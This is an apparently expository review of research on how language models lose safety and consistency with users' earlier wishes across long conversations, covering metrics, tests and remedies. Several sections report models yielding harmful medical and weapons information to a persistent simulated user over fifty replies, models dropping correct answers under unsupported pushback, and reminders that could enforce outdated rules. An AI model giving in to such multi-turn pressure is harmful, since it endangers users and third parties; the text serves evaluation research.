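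An assistant sometimes needs an early message to understand a later one. A question that looks harmless may mean something different from a person who said an hour ago that they wanted to hurt themselves. For long conversations of this sort, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It gives no starting rates, so 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. An assistant needs to keep track of both cues like this one about the person's state, which should make it less willing to grant the latest request, and instructions about its replies, such as "hints only".

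Progress between models has been uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that 98.7% of GPT-5.4's replies to difficult self-harm conversations broke no rule, compared with 91.7% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests ran without the filters that ChatGPT adds, and the table combines conversations of every length into one score per category.

The same card includes an estimate for ordinary use. OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply by GPT-5.5 and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. Replies that broke its mental health rules fell from about 0.03% to 0.02%. Failures are evidently rare per reply, but ChatGPT has so many users that even this rate affects many people. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports further gains over GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the danger is clear from the wider context rather than from an explicit request.

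### Harmful requests repeated over fifty replies

Salmani and Lewis (September 2026) measured how safety changes from one reply to the next, which OpenAI's figures don't show. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, they tested three small or medium-sized open models. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one of two harmful aims, specialised medical guidance or dangerous information about weapons. Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

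Salmani and Lewis count messages from both the user and the assistant, so their "depth 101" is the assistant's 51st reply. The table shows the percentage of safe replies at three points.

| Model | Request | First reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
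| Gemma 4 26B | medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma 4 26B | weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

Safety fell by an average of 47 points over the first five further replies and by another 19 over the next 45. The simulated user wanted the same thing throughout, so the drop came from the models doing more of what the user had asked for.

In the published example, Llama Guard rated more of the user's messages as safe over the course of the conversation, yet the assistant's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the model was responding to earlier turns, including its own concessions. Salmani and Lewis are cautious about this interpretation because a mildly worded message can still pursue a harmful aim. They also say they have not shown that length alone caused the decline. The study covered only two requests and no leading model, so it shows that such a decline can happen but gives little evidence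 of how common it is.

### Medical ethics and questions from children

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models with 2,345 three-turn Japanese conversations about medical ethics. Two model judges scored the safety of every reply from 1 to 10. The median score fell from 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third.

Three turns is a short conversation, and the requests became more harmful as it went on. A first reply could score well because the first question was harmless. The drop in the median therefore shows that models scored lower on more harmful requests, not that they became worse at handling the same request. The differences between models are more useful, because all of them faced the same escalation. Some models with extra medical training ended below 4, but a decline is not inevitable, since Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above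 9 throughout and GPT-5 stayed between 8 and 9.

In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026), the simulated user was a curious child between 7 and 11 who asked five questions in a row. A model judge scored each reply from 1 to 5 on safety of content, suitability for the age, emotional support, moral guidance and boundaries. The researchers measured the worst later decline as

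Δ = Q₁ − min(Q₂, Q₃, Q₄, Q₅)

where Q is the average score at each turn. It reached 0.959 points for the worst model. This measure is somewhat pessimistic, because the lowest of four scores will usually be below the first even if a model only varies at random. The average trend over the five turns is a better guide. It was clearly downward for the smaller Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and for Llama 3.3 70B, and close to flat for the GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Telling a model the child's age raised its scores but did not significantly slow the decline.

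Most of the decline came from stock refusals and a loss of warmth, not from more harmful content. Here the weaker models became colder and less helpful to a child, whereas the models that Salmani and Lewis tested gave in to a persistent user. A child who gets a stock refusal on the fourth question goes without the explanation they asked for, but a filter for dangerous text would not flag the refusal.

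### Length or pressure

In most of these tests, longer conversations also had more persistent users, more harmful requests or more bad replies already in the transcript. The best evidence that length is not the main cause comes from Lu and colleagues, who limited both coding and therapy chats to 15 turns and found that only the therapy chats took the models far from their default persona. Nobody has run an equally direct comparison for safety. The opinion study also suggests that length is not the main cause, since 80,000 words of reading changed fewer answers than ten rounds of debate, although the questions differed.

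The timing of the decline in the fifty-reply study also points to pressure. About 70% of the loss came before the sixth reply, whereas if each extra turn did the same damage, most of it would have come later. However, the decline might slow under either explanation, because a model whose safety has already fallen has less left to lose.

Length still matters because a longer conversation allows more pressure. In the medical exam, each new suggestion was another chance for the model to drop the right answer, and a single lapse counted as a failure. A lapse can also influence later replies, and OpenAI may be reproducing this effect when it seeds its tests with an older model's mistakes.

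Three versions of one conversation would separate the effects of length, user pressure and the assistant's own earlier concessions. In the first, the user chats harmlessly for fifty turns and then makes a harmful request. In the second, the user presses for it throughout. The third keeps the user's pressure but replaces the assistant's earlier replies with firm refusals. If the model still refuses at the end of the first version, length alone doesn't cause the failure. If it also refuses in the third but complies in the second, its own concessions are the main cause.

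## How to measure consistency with early wishes

The score for those three versions has to penalise a model both for dropping a wish that still holds and for continuing to follow one the user has changed. Most published measures penalise only one of these errors.

### Accuracy at each turn

The most direct measure checks every reply against the requirements in force at that turn. Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *One Battle After Another*, had a simulated user add, change and remove constraints while moving between topics. A conversation ended when the model had failed three turns in a row. If sₜ is 1 when reply t meets every current constraint and 0 when it doesn't, a conversation of N turns has

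accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

GPT-5 did best of the ten models, with an average of 66.4% over 150 conversations.

An average doesn't show the order in which failures happen. GPT-5 met every constraint in 73% of all turns. If its failures had been independent, three in a row would have taken about 68 turns, but its conversations lasted 19 turns on average. The failures therefore came in clusters, perhaps because constraints pile up or because one bad reply leads to another. A model that slips now and then could have the same accuracy as one that gives hints for forty turns and then never does again, but the two are very different for the essay student.

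Accuracy also mixes the difficulty of the task with the effect of the conversation. *When Users Change Their Minds* separates them with a single-turn control:

gap = share solved when the request comes in one message − share solved when it emerges from the conversation

In the hardest conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 18.4% of the tasks, compared with 59.2% when it received the final request directly. This gap doesn't show whether a wrong answer included a requirement the user had withdrawn or left out one that still held.

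### Distance from a model that keeps the goal in view

*Drift No More?* compares the tested model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which receives the user's original goal along with the conversation so far. At each turn t, the distance between them is

Dₜ = Σ qₜ(y) · ln(qₜ(y) / pₜ(y))

Here qₜ(y) is the probability the tested model gives to a continuation y, pₜ(y) is the reference model's probability for it, and the sum runs over all continuations. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. Suppose the only choice is between a hint and a finished sentence, and the reference model gives a hint 95% of the time. The divergence is 0.02 if the tested model gives a hint 90% of the time, and 0.56 if it gives one 60% of the time.

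In one experiment, models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points despite messages urging them to be more conversational or add an anecdote. In another, they played customers of a shop or an airline, so it tested them as simulated users rather than as assistants. Divergence fluctuated but didn't grow steadily over eight to ten turns. Reminding the simulated customers of their goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6% to 12%, and a model judge's ratings rose by about 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale.

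The researchers explain this with a model in which drift settles at a finite level:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

The function g is a systematic push or pull, η is random noise and δ is the effect of a reminder. The equilibrium, D*, is the level at which the expected change is zero. To estimate it, they fitted a straight line to the changes between turns:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ, so D* = −a / b

For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the equilibrium was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them. A negative b can be interpreted as a restoring force, because divergence then tends to fall after it has been high.

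However, noise produces the same pattern. If divergence varies randomly around a fixed average and each turn is independent of the last, a lower value will usually follow an unusually high one, and b will be close to −1. Four of the six published slopes lie between −0.96 and −1.25. The slope for LLaMA 3.1 8B with reminders is −2.44. With that slope, any deviation would change sign and grow by 44% every turn instead of settling. The 70B model's estimated equilibrium rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders. The paper gives the 8B model's baseline divergence as 5.83 in one table and 0.42 in another without explaining the difference.

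The data therefore support the narrower conclusion that drift did not build up over ten turns and that reminders helped somewhat. Ten turns are too few to establish a long-run level, and Canaverde and colleagues found substantial losses by turn 50.

How well divergence measures consistency depends on the reference. A hint in unusual words counts as drift if GPT-4.1 would have phrased it differently. If the user revises the goal but the reference still follows the original, a model that correctly follows the revision gets a worse score. In the bullet-point task, resisting "make it more conversational" was right because the format rules came from the system prompt. If the user had set those rules, the same message would have been a revision.

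### Drift scores and probe questions

A NeurIPS workshop paper from 2025, *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, proposes an Intent Drift Score that combines signals about a conversation's meaning, structure and timing. The score is "prefix-monotone", so adding turns can move it in only one direction. For a measure of drift, that direction is presumably upwards:

IDS(turns 1 to t) ≤ IDS(turns 1 to t + 1)

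The score had a correlation above 0.82 with human ratings and detected drift earlier than older measures based on word overlap. Because it only rises, it works well for flagging drift but can't show recovery. If the assistant wrote one paragraph at turn 12 and then gave hints for the rest of the chat, its final score would be no better than it was just after the lapse.

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, ask the model questions instead. They studied models that played clients seeking advice, each with its own persona. The model answered fixed questions about the client's concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation, then answered them again at later turns. If A₀ is the first answer and Aₜ the answer at turn t,

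driftₜ = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

E converts an answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Luo and Laban used this measure to test a different way of labelling speakers in the transcript and found that it lowered average drift by up to 0.04.

The same method could track a user's wish by asking the model, "What kind of help does this student want?" Researchers would have to ask this in a copy of the chat, because leaving the question in the original would remind the model of the wish. Even a model that answers correctly may not behave correctly. Menon and colleagues found models that could identify the right goal but struggled to act on it. The distance also doesn't show whether an answer is right. "She wants hints" and "she no longer wants hints" share most of their words and may get similar numbers. If the student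 changes her wish and the model correctly updates its answer, the update counts as drift.

### Time to the first failure

Medical researchers often measure how long patients survive after a treatment, and the same mathematics can describe how long a model keeps to a wish. The hazard, h(t), is the probability that the model first fails at turn t if it hasn't failed before. The probability of getting through t turns without a failure is

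S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

A small chance of failure at each turn adds up over a long chat. A model with a 1.2% chance of breaking the hints rule at each turn would follow it through all sixty turns in only 48% of chats.

Some conversations end before the model fails, which statisticians call censoring. The usual remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, replaces h(t) with the number of first failures at turn t divided by the number of conversations that reached turn t without an earlier failure. Suppose 10 of 100 conversations fail at turn 10, 30 others end soon afterwards, and 12 of the remaining 60 fail at turn 20. The estimated survival is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, lower than the 78% of conversations with no observed failure.

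*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied survival analysis to nine models that had answered a factual question correctly and then faced up to eight messages of pushback. Abrupt changes between consecutive messages were associated with earlier failure. The paper also reports that accumulated change protects a model, but elsewhere describes the conversations with the most accumulated change as failing soonest, so the effect of slow drift in the user's messages is unclear.

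The estimate assumes that chats which end early would have gone much like those that continue, which is doubtful outside the laboratory. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), a study of how users' requests develop over a conversation, notes that longer conversations differ from shorter ones in the task and in how both user and model behave. A student who leaves after a disappointing reply at turn 15 might have received a finished paragraph soon after. A survival curve also stops at the first lapse, so it doesn't show whether the model recovered. If the user withdraws the wish, the count must exclude the conversation from that point on, because the model no longer has a wish to follow.

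### Why retention alone misleads

A model that always followed the user's first message would have perfect retention and a survival curve that never dropped, but it would be useless to a student whose deadline had moved to tonight and who had clearly asked for finished text.

A system that updates on every weak cue also fails, because the cues can eventually outweigh a wish that still holds, as in the odds for the essay chat. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) makes this argument formally and adds that a system that never updates fails when the user really changes.

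Researchers who study how models respond to disagreement about facts measure both errors. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) count how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects without evidence, and how often it corrects a wrong answer when given evidence. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist objections made without evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, the trained model gave in 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected itself 49 to 54 points less often. A test of resistance alone would have shown only the improvement. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) uses a similar pair of scores for good and bad persuasion.

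Wishes and facts need different rules for when an assistant should update. A user who says "I don't want hints any more" has normally given the assistant all the evidence it needs about that wish, whereas "I don't think that's right" is no evidence about who composed a concerto. Training a model to resist unsupported objections could therefore make it slower to accept revised wishes, though Ma and colleagues didn't test this.

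### A two-sided test

A fair test has to measure retention and uptake on the same tasks. The design below is new, though it borrows from existing tests, and nobody has run it. It varies whether the user states the wish at the start, whether the middle turns contain neutral or contrary cues, and whether the user explicitly revises the wish before the last message. In the essay chat, the last message is always "can you make this flow?"

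| Opening wish | Cues | Revision | Right reply | What the case measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hints only | neutral | none | hint | retention |
| hints only | contrary | none | hint | retention under pressure |
| hints only | neutral | "write it out from now on" | finished text | uptake |
| hints only | contrary | "write it out from now on" | finished text | uptake when the cues agree with the revision |
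| none | neutral | none | either | how often the model gives hints anyway |
| none | contrary | none | either | the effect of the cues alone |
| none | neutral | "write it out from now on" | finished text | whether the model can follow the new instruction |
| none | contrary | "write it out from now on" | finished text | the same, when the cues agree with it |

Neutral turns might be about citation style, while contrary ones would be requests for rewording. The opening message should say that the student will get tired and ask for repairs but will still want hints, so that the second row has a clear right answer. The first four rows should all use this message. Contrary cues point the same way as the revision, so high uptake of the revision in the fourth row proves little. The third row is harder, especially if the assistant has given only hints so far and the model tends to copy its own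 replies.

The four cases without an opening wish show how much difference the wish makes. If a model gives hints 30% of the time without it, 90% retention is less impressive than it looks. *TPBench* (2026), a test of ways to shorten dialogues, used a related control: it deleted the message in which a user updated a request, and separately deleted a message of similar length and position. On one set of conversations, accuracy was about 80% after the control deletion and about 40% after the update was deleted. It fell to 2% only when the test also removed every other message that contained the answer. A test of the essay chat would likewise have to remove any later reply that mentions the hints rule, or the wish would still be in the transcript.

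### Combining retention and uptake

Signal detection theory can combine the two scores. It measures how well an observer distinguishes two situations separately from which response they tend to favour. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of when models should use a tool. Two small models had nearly the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely used the tool even when it should have, while the other used it most of the time, often without a reason. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same analysis to refusals of safe and unsafe requests.

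For early wishes, the signal is that the wish still holds and the response is to follow it. Retention is then the hit rate. Following the old wish after a revision is a false alarm, and its rate is 1 − uptake if every reply follows either the old wish or the new one. The two indices are

d′ = z(retention) − z(1 − uptake)

c = −½ [z(retention) + z(1 − uptake)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) ≈ 1.28. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes the two situations better. A negative c indicates a bias towards the old wish, and a positive c indicates a bias towards the new one.

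Suppose model A has a retention of 0.90 and an uptake of 0.60. Its d′ is 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53. Model B has a retention of 0.75 and an uptake of 0.90, so its d′ is 0.67 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.96 (calculated from unrounded values). Model B separates the cases better, although its retention is lower. The third model in the table shows a limit of the index.

| Model | Retention | Uptake | Average | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
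| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.750 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.825 | 1.96 | +0.30 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.795 | 2.58 | −1.04 |

C has the highest d′ but makes more mistakes than B when both kinds of case are equally common, because d′ rises a lot when a score moves from 0.90 to 0.99. If C's lean towards old wishes could be corrected without affecting its d′, it would reach about 0.90 on both scores, so d′ describes what a model could achieve. The average describes what a model does now, so it should decide which one to use today when both errors are equally serious. d′ and c help to explain what is wrong with each model.

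A model that never updates has a retention of 1 and an uptake of 0, and z is infinite at both values. The standard correction adds half a case to each count of old-wish replies and one to each total. If there are equal numbers of both kinds of case, the two z values then cancel and d′ is zero, as it should be for a model that can't distinguish a wish that still stands from a revised one.

These scores need a fair number of conversations. With 100 of each kind, the difference of 0.42 between A and B has a standard error of about 0.31, so it could easily be due to chance. About 200 of each kind would be enough for conventional statistical significance if the difference stayed the same.

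The formula also assumes that the evidence is equally variable in both situations. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, studied the confidence of three small models in their factual answers and found unequal variability in all 42 conditions. An alternative index allows for this:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [s · z(retention) − z(1 − uptake)]

Here s is the standard deviation for the revised cases divided by the standard deviation for the other cases. With s = 0.6, within the range Cacioli found, A scores 1.24 and B scores 2.04. A would overtake B only if s were above about 1.7. Nobody has estimated s for users' wishes.

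Some replies fit neither category because the assistant asks which kind of help the student wants. The simplest solution is to let the simulated student answer truthfully, score the reply that follows, and report how often the model asked. Without that last figure, an assistant that asked before every reply would look perfect. The test should also include proposals that the user rejects, since a model might score high on uptake by reacting to any mention of finished text.

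### The number of cues that outweigh a statement

The second row of the test can also show how much weight a model gives to the opening statement. Researchers would run it with different numbers of contrary cues, n, and fit a curve to the share of replies that still follow the wish:

P(follow) = 1 / (1 + e^(a(n − n₅₀)))

The model follows the wish half the time at n₅₀ cues, and a measures how sharply that rate falls as cues accumulate. If two models both have an n₅₀ of 20, the one with a = 0.5 follows the wish 99% of the time after ten cues, while the one with a = 0.1 follows it only 73% of the time. Dong and colleagues use a curve of this form to relate a model's decision to act to the strength of the evidence.

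The invented odds for the essay chat give an n₅₀ of ln 99 / ln 1.2, or about 25. Camassa and Shiller use a similar measure, but they count contrary replies from the assistant. A test of users' wishes should vary the user's requests and the assistant's replies separately.

A higher n₅₀ isn't always better, since a model that ignored all cues would never reach it. A good model should have a higher n₅₀ for "hints only, even when I get tired" than for "maybe start with hints". The estimate needs data on both sides of the halfway point. For 9 of the 21 models whose thresholds Dong and colleagues could estimate well, the observed rate never reached one half, so the crossing point came from the fitted curve alone. If a model still follows the wish after fifty cues, reporting "more than 50" is more honest than extrapolating.

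### Length, simulators and judges

Longer conversations usually contain more of whatever is being studied, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of length. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, the hardest conversations had more withdrawn requirements than the easiest, but they also averaged 37 turns instead of 13. All eight cases in the two-sided test should therefore have the same number of turns and roughly the same amount of text. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* recommends comparing the full history with the user's messages alone and with the last message alone, which would show how much of an effect depends on the assistant's earlier replies.

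User simulators can lose track of their own instructions. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) gave simulated customers long lists of bookings to attempt in a fixed order. One simulator, told to try Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday in turn, skipped from Monday to Friday. Another simulator completed 62.8% of its workflows correctly when the assistant reported only which task had succeeded or failed, and 92.8% when the assistant restated the details of each attempt. A comparison of two assistants could therefore favour the one that restates more details, even if both handle requests equally well.

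Repeating the whole goal to this simulator at every turn lowered its success from 72.6% to 64.2%. Having it record what it had tried, what had happened and what to do next raised success to 93.2% and made the assistant's style matter much less, although the same method made the smallest simulator less reliable. In the essay test, a simulated student that lost track of its goal might write "just do it for me" in a conversation where it was not supposed to revise its earlier wish. The assistant would be right to comply, but the test would record a failure. Someone has to check the user's messages for such slips before scoring the replies.

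Even a simulator that follows its script may be unrealistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative, which made assistants more successful with them than with people. *SimulatorArena* (2025), however, concludes that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for users. Repeating a sample of the conversations with real students would be sensible, particularly because a cooperative simulator may state changed intentions more clearly than students do.

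Errors by a model judge can affect some models more than others. Suppose the judge is as strict as the one that Canaverde and colleagues used, which recognised 98.8% of violations but only 88.3% of compliant replies. If it checks every reply for compliance with the hints rule, model A's d′ falls from 1.53 to about 1.18 and model B's from 1.96 to about 1.71. The judge has widened the gap between them. If its error rates are known, a simple correction recovers the true share of compliant replies from the measured share, m:

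true share = (m − 0.012) / (0.883 − 0.012)

However, the error rates may vary. Luo and Laban used a model judge to detect simulated clients who had slipped into the adviser's role. With ordinary transcripts and one pair of models, the judge flagged 4% of conversations, while people found the problem in 12%. With relabelled transcripts and another pair of models, it flagged 24%, while people found no cases. Correcting the second set of results with error rates from the first would have made them less accurate.

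The earlier conversation can also affect the judge's score. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), a study of role-playing models, showed a judge the same weak reply after a well-written history and after a poorly written one. The reply got a lower score after the well-written history, apparently because the contrast was greater. To check a rule as simple as "no finished sentences", the judge may need only the rule, the latest request and the reply.

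### Scripted and live histories

Researchers who write the whole history in advance can give every model the same text and change one message at a time. But a model may then have to continue replies that it would never have written, and the choice of history can change which model ranks higher. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro when both continued good histories, but below it when both continued degraded ones.

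In a live conversation, each model's replies affect the rest of the conversation. This is closer to real use but makes it harder to tell why two models differ, because their conversations have diverged by the end.

A compromise is to record live conversations and replay them with changes. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took 2,973 conversations in which users revealed a task piece by piece, kept the users' messages and replaced every earlier assistant reply with "Acknowledged". Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller sample, replacements as long as the original replies had almost the same effect as short ones (0.068 and 0.069), so the gain didn't come from shortening the text. Researchers dispute why models get lost in such conversations, and the small average effect suggests that a model's earlier replies are seldom the main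 cause. However, the average may be small because those replies hurt in some chats and help in others.

They then selected 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Each conversation had about six replacements to try, so some improvements would have occurred by chance. For one model, the researchers also replayed conversations without changes, and editing produced a larger average gain than replaying alone. The two-sided test also needs unchanged replays as a control.

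A replay keeps the user's messages fixed even when the assistant's replies change, so the earlier the change, the less realistic the replay. If the assistant had given a hint at turn 12, the student might have tried another sentence instead of asking for the next repair. Replays are therefore best for measuring how much a statement affects a model's replies, and live conversations are best for estimating how often a student would stop getting the help they asked for.

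### Cases where people disagree about the right reply

Retention and uptake have no clear meaning when people disagree about what the user wants. Several people could read each conversation up to the last message, without seeing any model's reply, and decide whether the early wish still holds. Cases where nearly all of them agree can count towards the main score, and the rest can be used to measure how often a model asks the user what they want. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, a check recovered the intended final request in 95% of the test conversations, but those tasks had definite requirements. Readers would probably agree less often about the original essay chat, because the student never mentioned getting tired.

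Leaving out every disputed case would make the test too easy, because the hardest cases are those in which a user's wishes change slowly and the user never clearly revises them. Researchers could report results for disputed cases separately, under each interpretation of what the user wants. Self-binding requests, in which a user asks the assistant to hold them to a wish even if they later change their mind, need the same treatment because people disagree about whether an assistant should enforce them.

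### Whether users can settle the question afterwards

A student knows more about their own wishes than any outside reader does, but the chat may have changed those wishes by the time it ends, as it did for Alice and her fast food in the example by Carroll and colleagues. Asking the student at the end whether the assistant gave the help they wanted may therefore not measure consistency with their early wishes. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) tracked people's stated beliefs during persuasive dialogues and found that these beliefs moved in two broad patterns. The study tracked beliefs about particular claims, so it only suggests that preferences about help could shift in a similar way.

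*The Prompt Is Not the Query* points out that a new request late in a conversation may reveal something the user wanted all along, something they have just worked out, or something the model led them to want. Chat logs can't show which of these is true. Private notes written during the chat, like those Jin and colleagues collected, would help to date a change of mind, but they wouldn't show what caused it.

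An experiment could show whether users' approval depends on which kind of help they receive. It would randomly assign students who open with the same request for hints to an assistant that keeps giving hints or one that gradually moves to finished text. At the end, and again a week later, both groups would say whether they had received the kind of help they wanted. If 80% of each group said yes, approval would be a poor guide to which assistant had acted correctly. If 85% of the first group and 50% of the second said yes, approval would be more informative, provided that few students had left early. Even then, the difference might partly reflect what each assistant had taught the students to value.

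A user's opinion of the help is most useful as evidence when it goes against the influence of the chat. A student who has received forty finished sentences and says "I wish you'd stuck to hints" has kept the original wish or returned to it. A student who is pleased with the finished essay may have changed their mind for good reasons, or may just have got used to the help.

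## Ways to keep an early intention in force

Students who have got used to finished paragraphs can't reliably judge afterwards whether the assistant should have kept to hints, so it is better to keep their original intention from getting lost during the chat. Developers can repeat the intention to the model, keep a written record of it, train the model to handle it better, or show it to the user. All of these may raise retention, but most can also lower uptake, because they may keep reinforcing an old intention after the user has changed it.

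### Reminders

The easiest remedy is to repeat the intention near the end of the text the model reads. Goal reminders modestly reduced divergence in *Drift No More?*, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* compares several kinds of reminder. In its tests, four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the simulated student. After every four messages, four model judges rated 18 symptoms, for a total between 0 and 54. Without any intervention, the character lost most of its symptoms by the end of the conversation, with the average total falling from 27.5 to 7.6.

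The researchers ran 200 conversations in each condition:

| Intervention | Timing | Cut in rate of decline | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.6 |
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its persona | fixed | 22% | 10.9 |
| The same two sentences | when drift is detected | 27% | 10.6 |
| The full persona again | fixed | 35% | 13.2 |
| The full persona again | when drift is detected | 38% | 12.9 |
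| An instruction about specific behaviours | when drift is detected | 87% | 18.9 |

Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than a general reminder, and waiting for drift before sending a reminder had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule. The effect also wore off quickly. The software showed each reminder to the model for only one reply. On the fixed schedule, scores fell by about five points from one rating to the next when no reminder came between them, and hardly changed when one did.

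The 87% probably overstates what a specific instruction can do. In that condition, another model received the judges' initial and latest ratings of all 18 symptoms, then instructed the simulated student which symptoms to show more or less. The same judges then rated the same symptoms, so the instructions were based on the measure used to score the result. The study also concerns personas held by simulators rather than users' wishes. Because the persona never changed, the results don't show how reminders affect uptake of a changed intention.

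A reminder can only help if the model broke the rule because it had lost sight of it. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), models restated their brief after turns 2 and 4 of a conversation that put pressure on it. The rate at which they broke constraints they could recall fell from 98.7% to 86.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B. The rate barely changed for Llama 3.3 70B and stayed at 25.0% for Gemini Pro.

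### When the reminder is out of date

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) describes a conversation in which GPT-5.4 recommended $349 headphones eight turns after receiving a rule against anything over $50. In the study's reminder, a constraint is "currently active" and the model must apply it from then on "without exception". If a shopper had set the $50 limit and later wrote, "I got a bonus, so anything under $400 is fine", a reminder with this wording would still require the model to enforce the old limit. If the software sent the reminder as a system or developer message, OpenAI's chain of command would also rank it above anything the shopper typed, including the new limit.

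Reminding the model of an outdated request does little harm when the request is about headphones. But suppose someone asks for high-potassium recipes and later writes that they have kidney disease and their doctor wants them to eat less potassium. A reminder of the first request every ten turns could lead the model to suggest meals that are dangerous for them.

Automatic drift detection doesn't solve this. The software in the persona study used the first rating as its standard and treated any large departure from it as drift. Under the same rule, it would correct an assistant that rightly switched to finished text after the student asked for it.

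A safer reminder would state what the user asked for and when, for example: "At turn 1 the student asked for hints and no finished sentences. Follow this unless they have changed it since." The model would still have to find any later change, but the reminder would no longer contradict it.

### Written records

Software can also look for changes in the user's requirements and keep a list of those still in force. *When Users Change Their Minds* tests such a system, StateForge, on 125 tasks. A separate model removes requirements the user has replaced or withdrawn, along with any conclusions that depended on them, and passes the rest to the assistant. This raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. A perfectly accurate record raised it to 0.549, still well below the 0.778 achieved when the complete request came in one message.

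Two ordinary methods of shortening the history scored 0.354 and 0.392, so condensing the conversation did not reliably help. A summary can keep both the old value and the new one without making clear which applies. The gap that remained with a perfect record may exist because the assistant could still read the old conversation. Liu and colleagues' mediator, which hid the old conversation from the assistant, recovered more of the loss, though on different tasks.

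It also matters what the record contains. Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, had simulated users add, change and withdraw rules about form, such as a word limit or a ban on a certain word. Besides retention, they measured relapse, the share of withdrawn or replaced rules that a reply still follows. They counted only rules that a reply would rarely satisfy by accident. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on 300 conversations:

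| What the model receives | Retention | Relapse |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 80% | 13% |
| An exact record of the rules in force | 88% | 15% |
| The same record, plus withdrawn rules marked as not to be followed | 87% | 38% |

The record of current rules improved retention and made no clear difference to relapse. Naming the withdrawn rules in the record nearly tripled relapse, even with an instruction not to follow them. In the tests with rejected proposals, mentioning an idea was also often enough to get it into the answer. If the student no longer wants hints, the record should therefore include "write finished text" and omit the old rule.

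A small model can't reliably keep the record itself. When Varshney and Yadav told Llama 3.1 8B to write down the current rules before each reply, retention fell from 79% to 59% and relapse rose from 11% to 16%. The model's record was entirely correct only 0.3% of the time. Larger models would presumably do better, but a wrong record can be worse than none because the model treats it as correct.

Some products let users keep the record. Programmers who use Anthropic's coding assistant, for example, can write standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, which makes an explicit change easy to record. *Semantic Commit* (2025) argues that people need help noticing when a new entry conflicts with an old one, and that settling the conflict may require asking them what they meant. A file like this is less useful when the user has forgotten a rule, such as the one that kept Illingworth's research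 tool from collecting preprints, because the user has to open the file to find it.

### Training a model on its own single-message answers

Models are usually much better at a task when they receive all of it at once. Self-distillation uses this by having one copy of a model teach another. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, do it as follows:

1. They take a task with a known answer and split it into pieces.
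2. One copy, which I'll call the learner, receives the pieces over several turns and writes its own replies along the way.
3. The other copy, the teacher, receives all the pieces as a list in one message and writes an answer.
4. Both copies go through the teacher's answer token by token. At each position they give probabilities for the next token, p for the teacher and q for the learner.
5. Training adjusts the learner so that q moves closer to p. The teacher stays as it was.

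The distance between the two is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over the answer:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q) / 2

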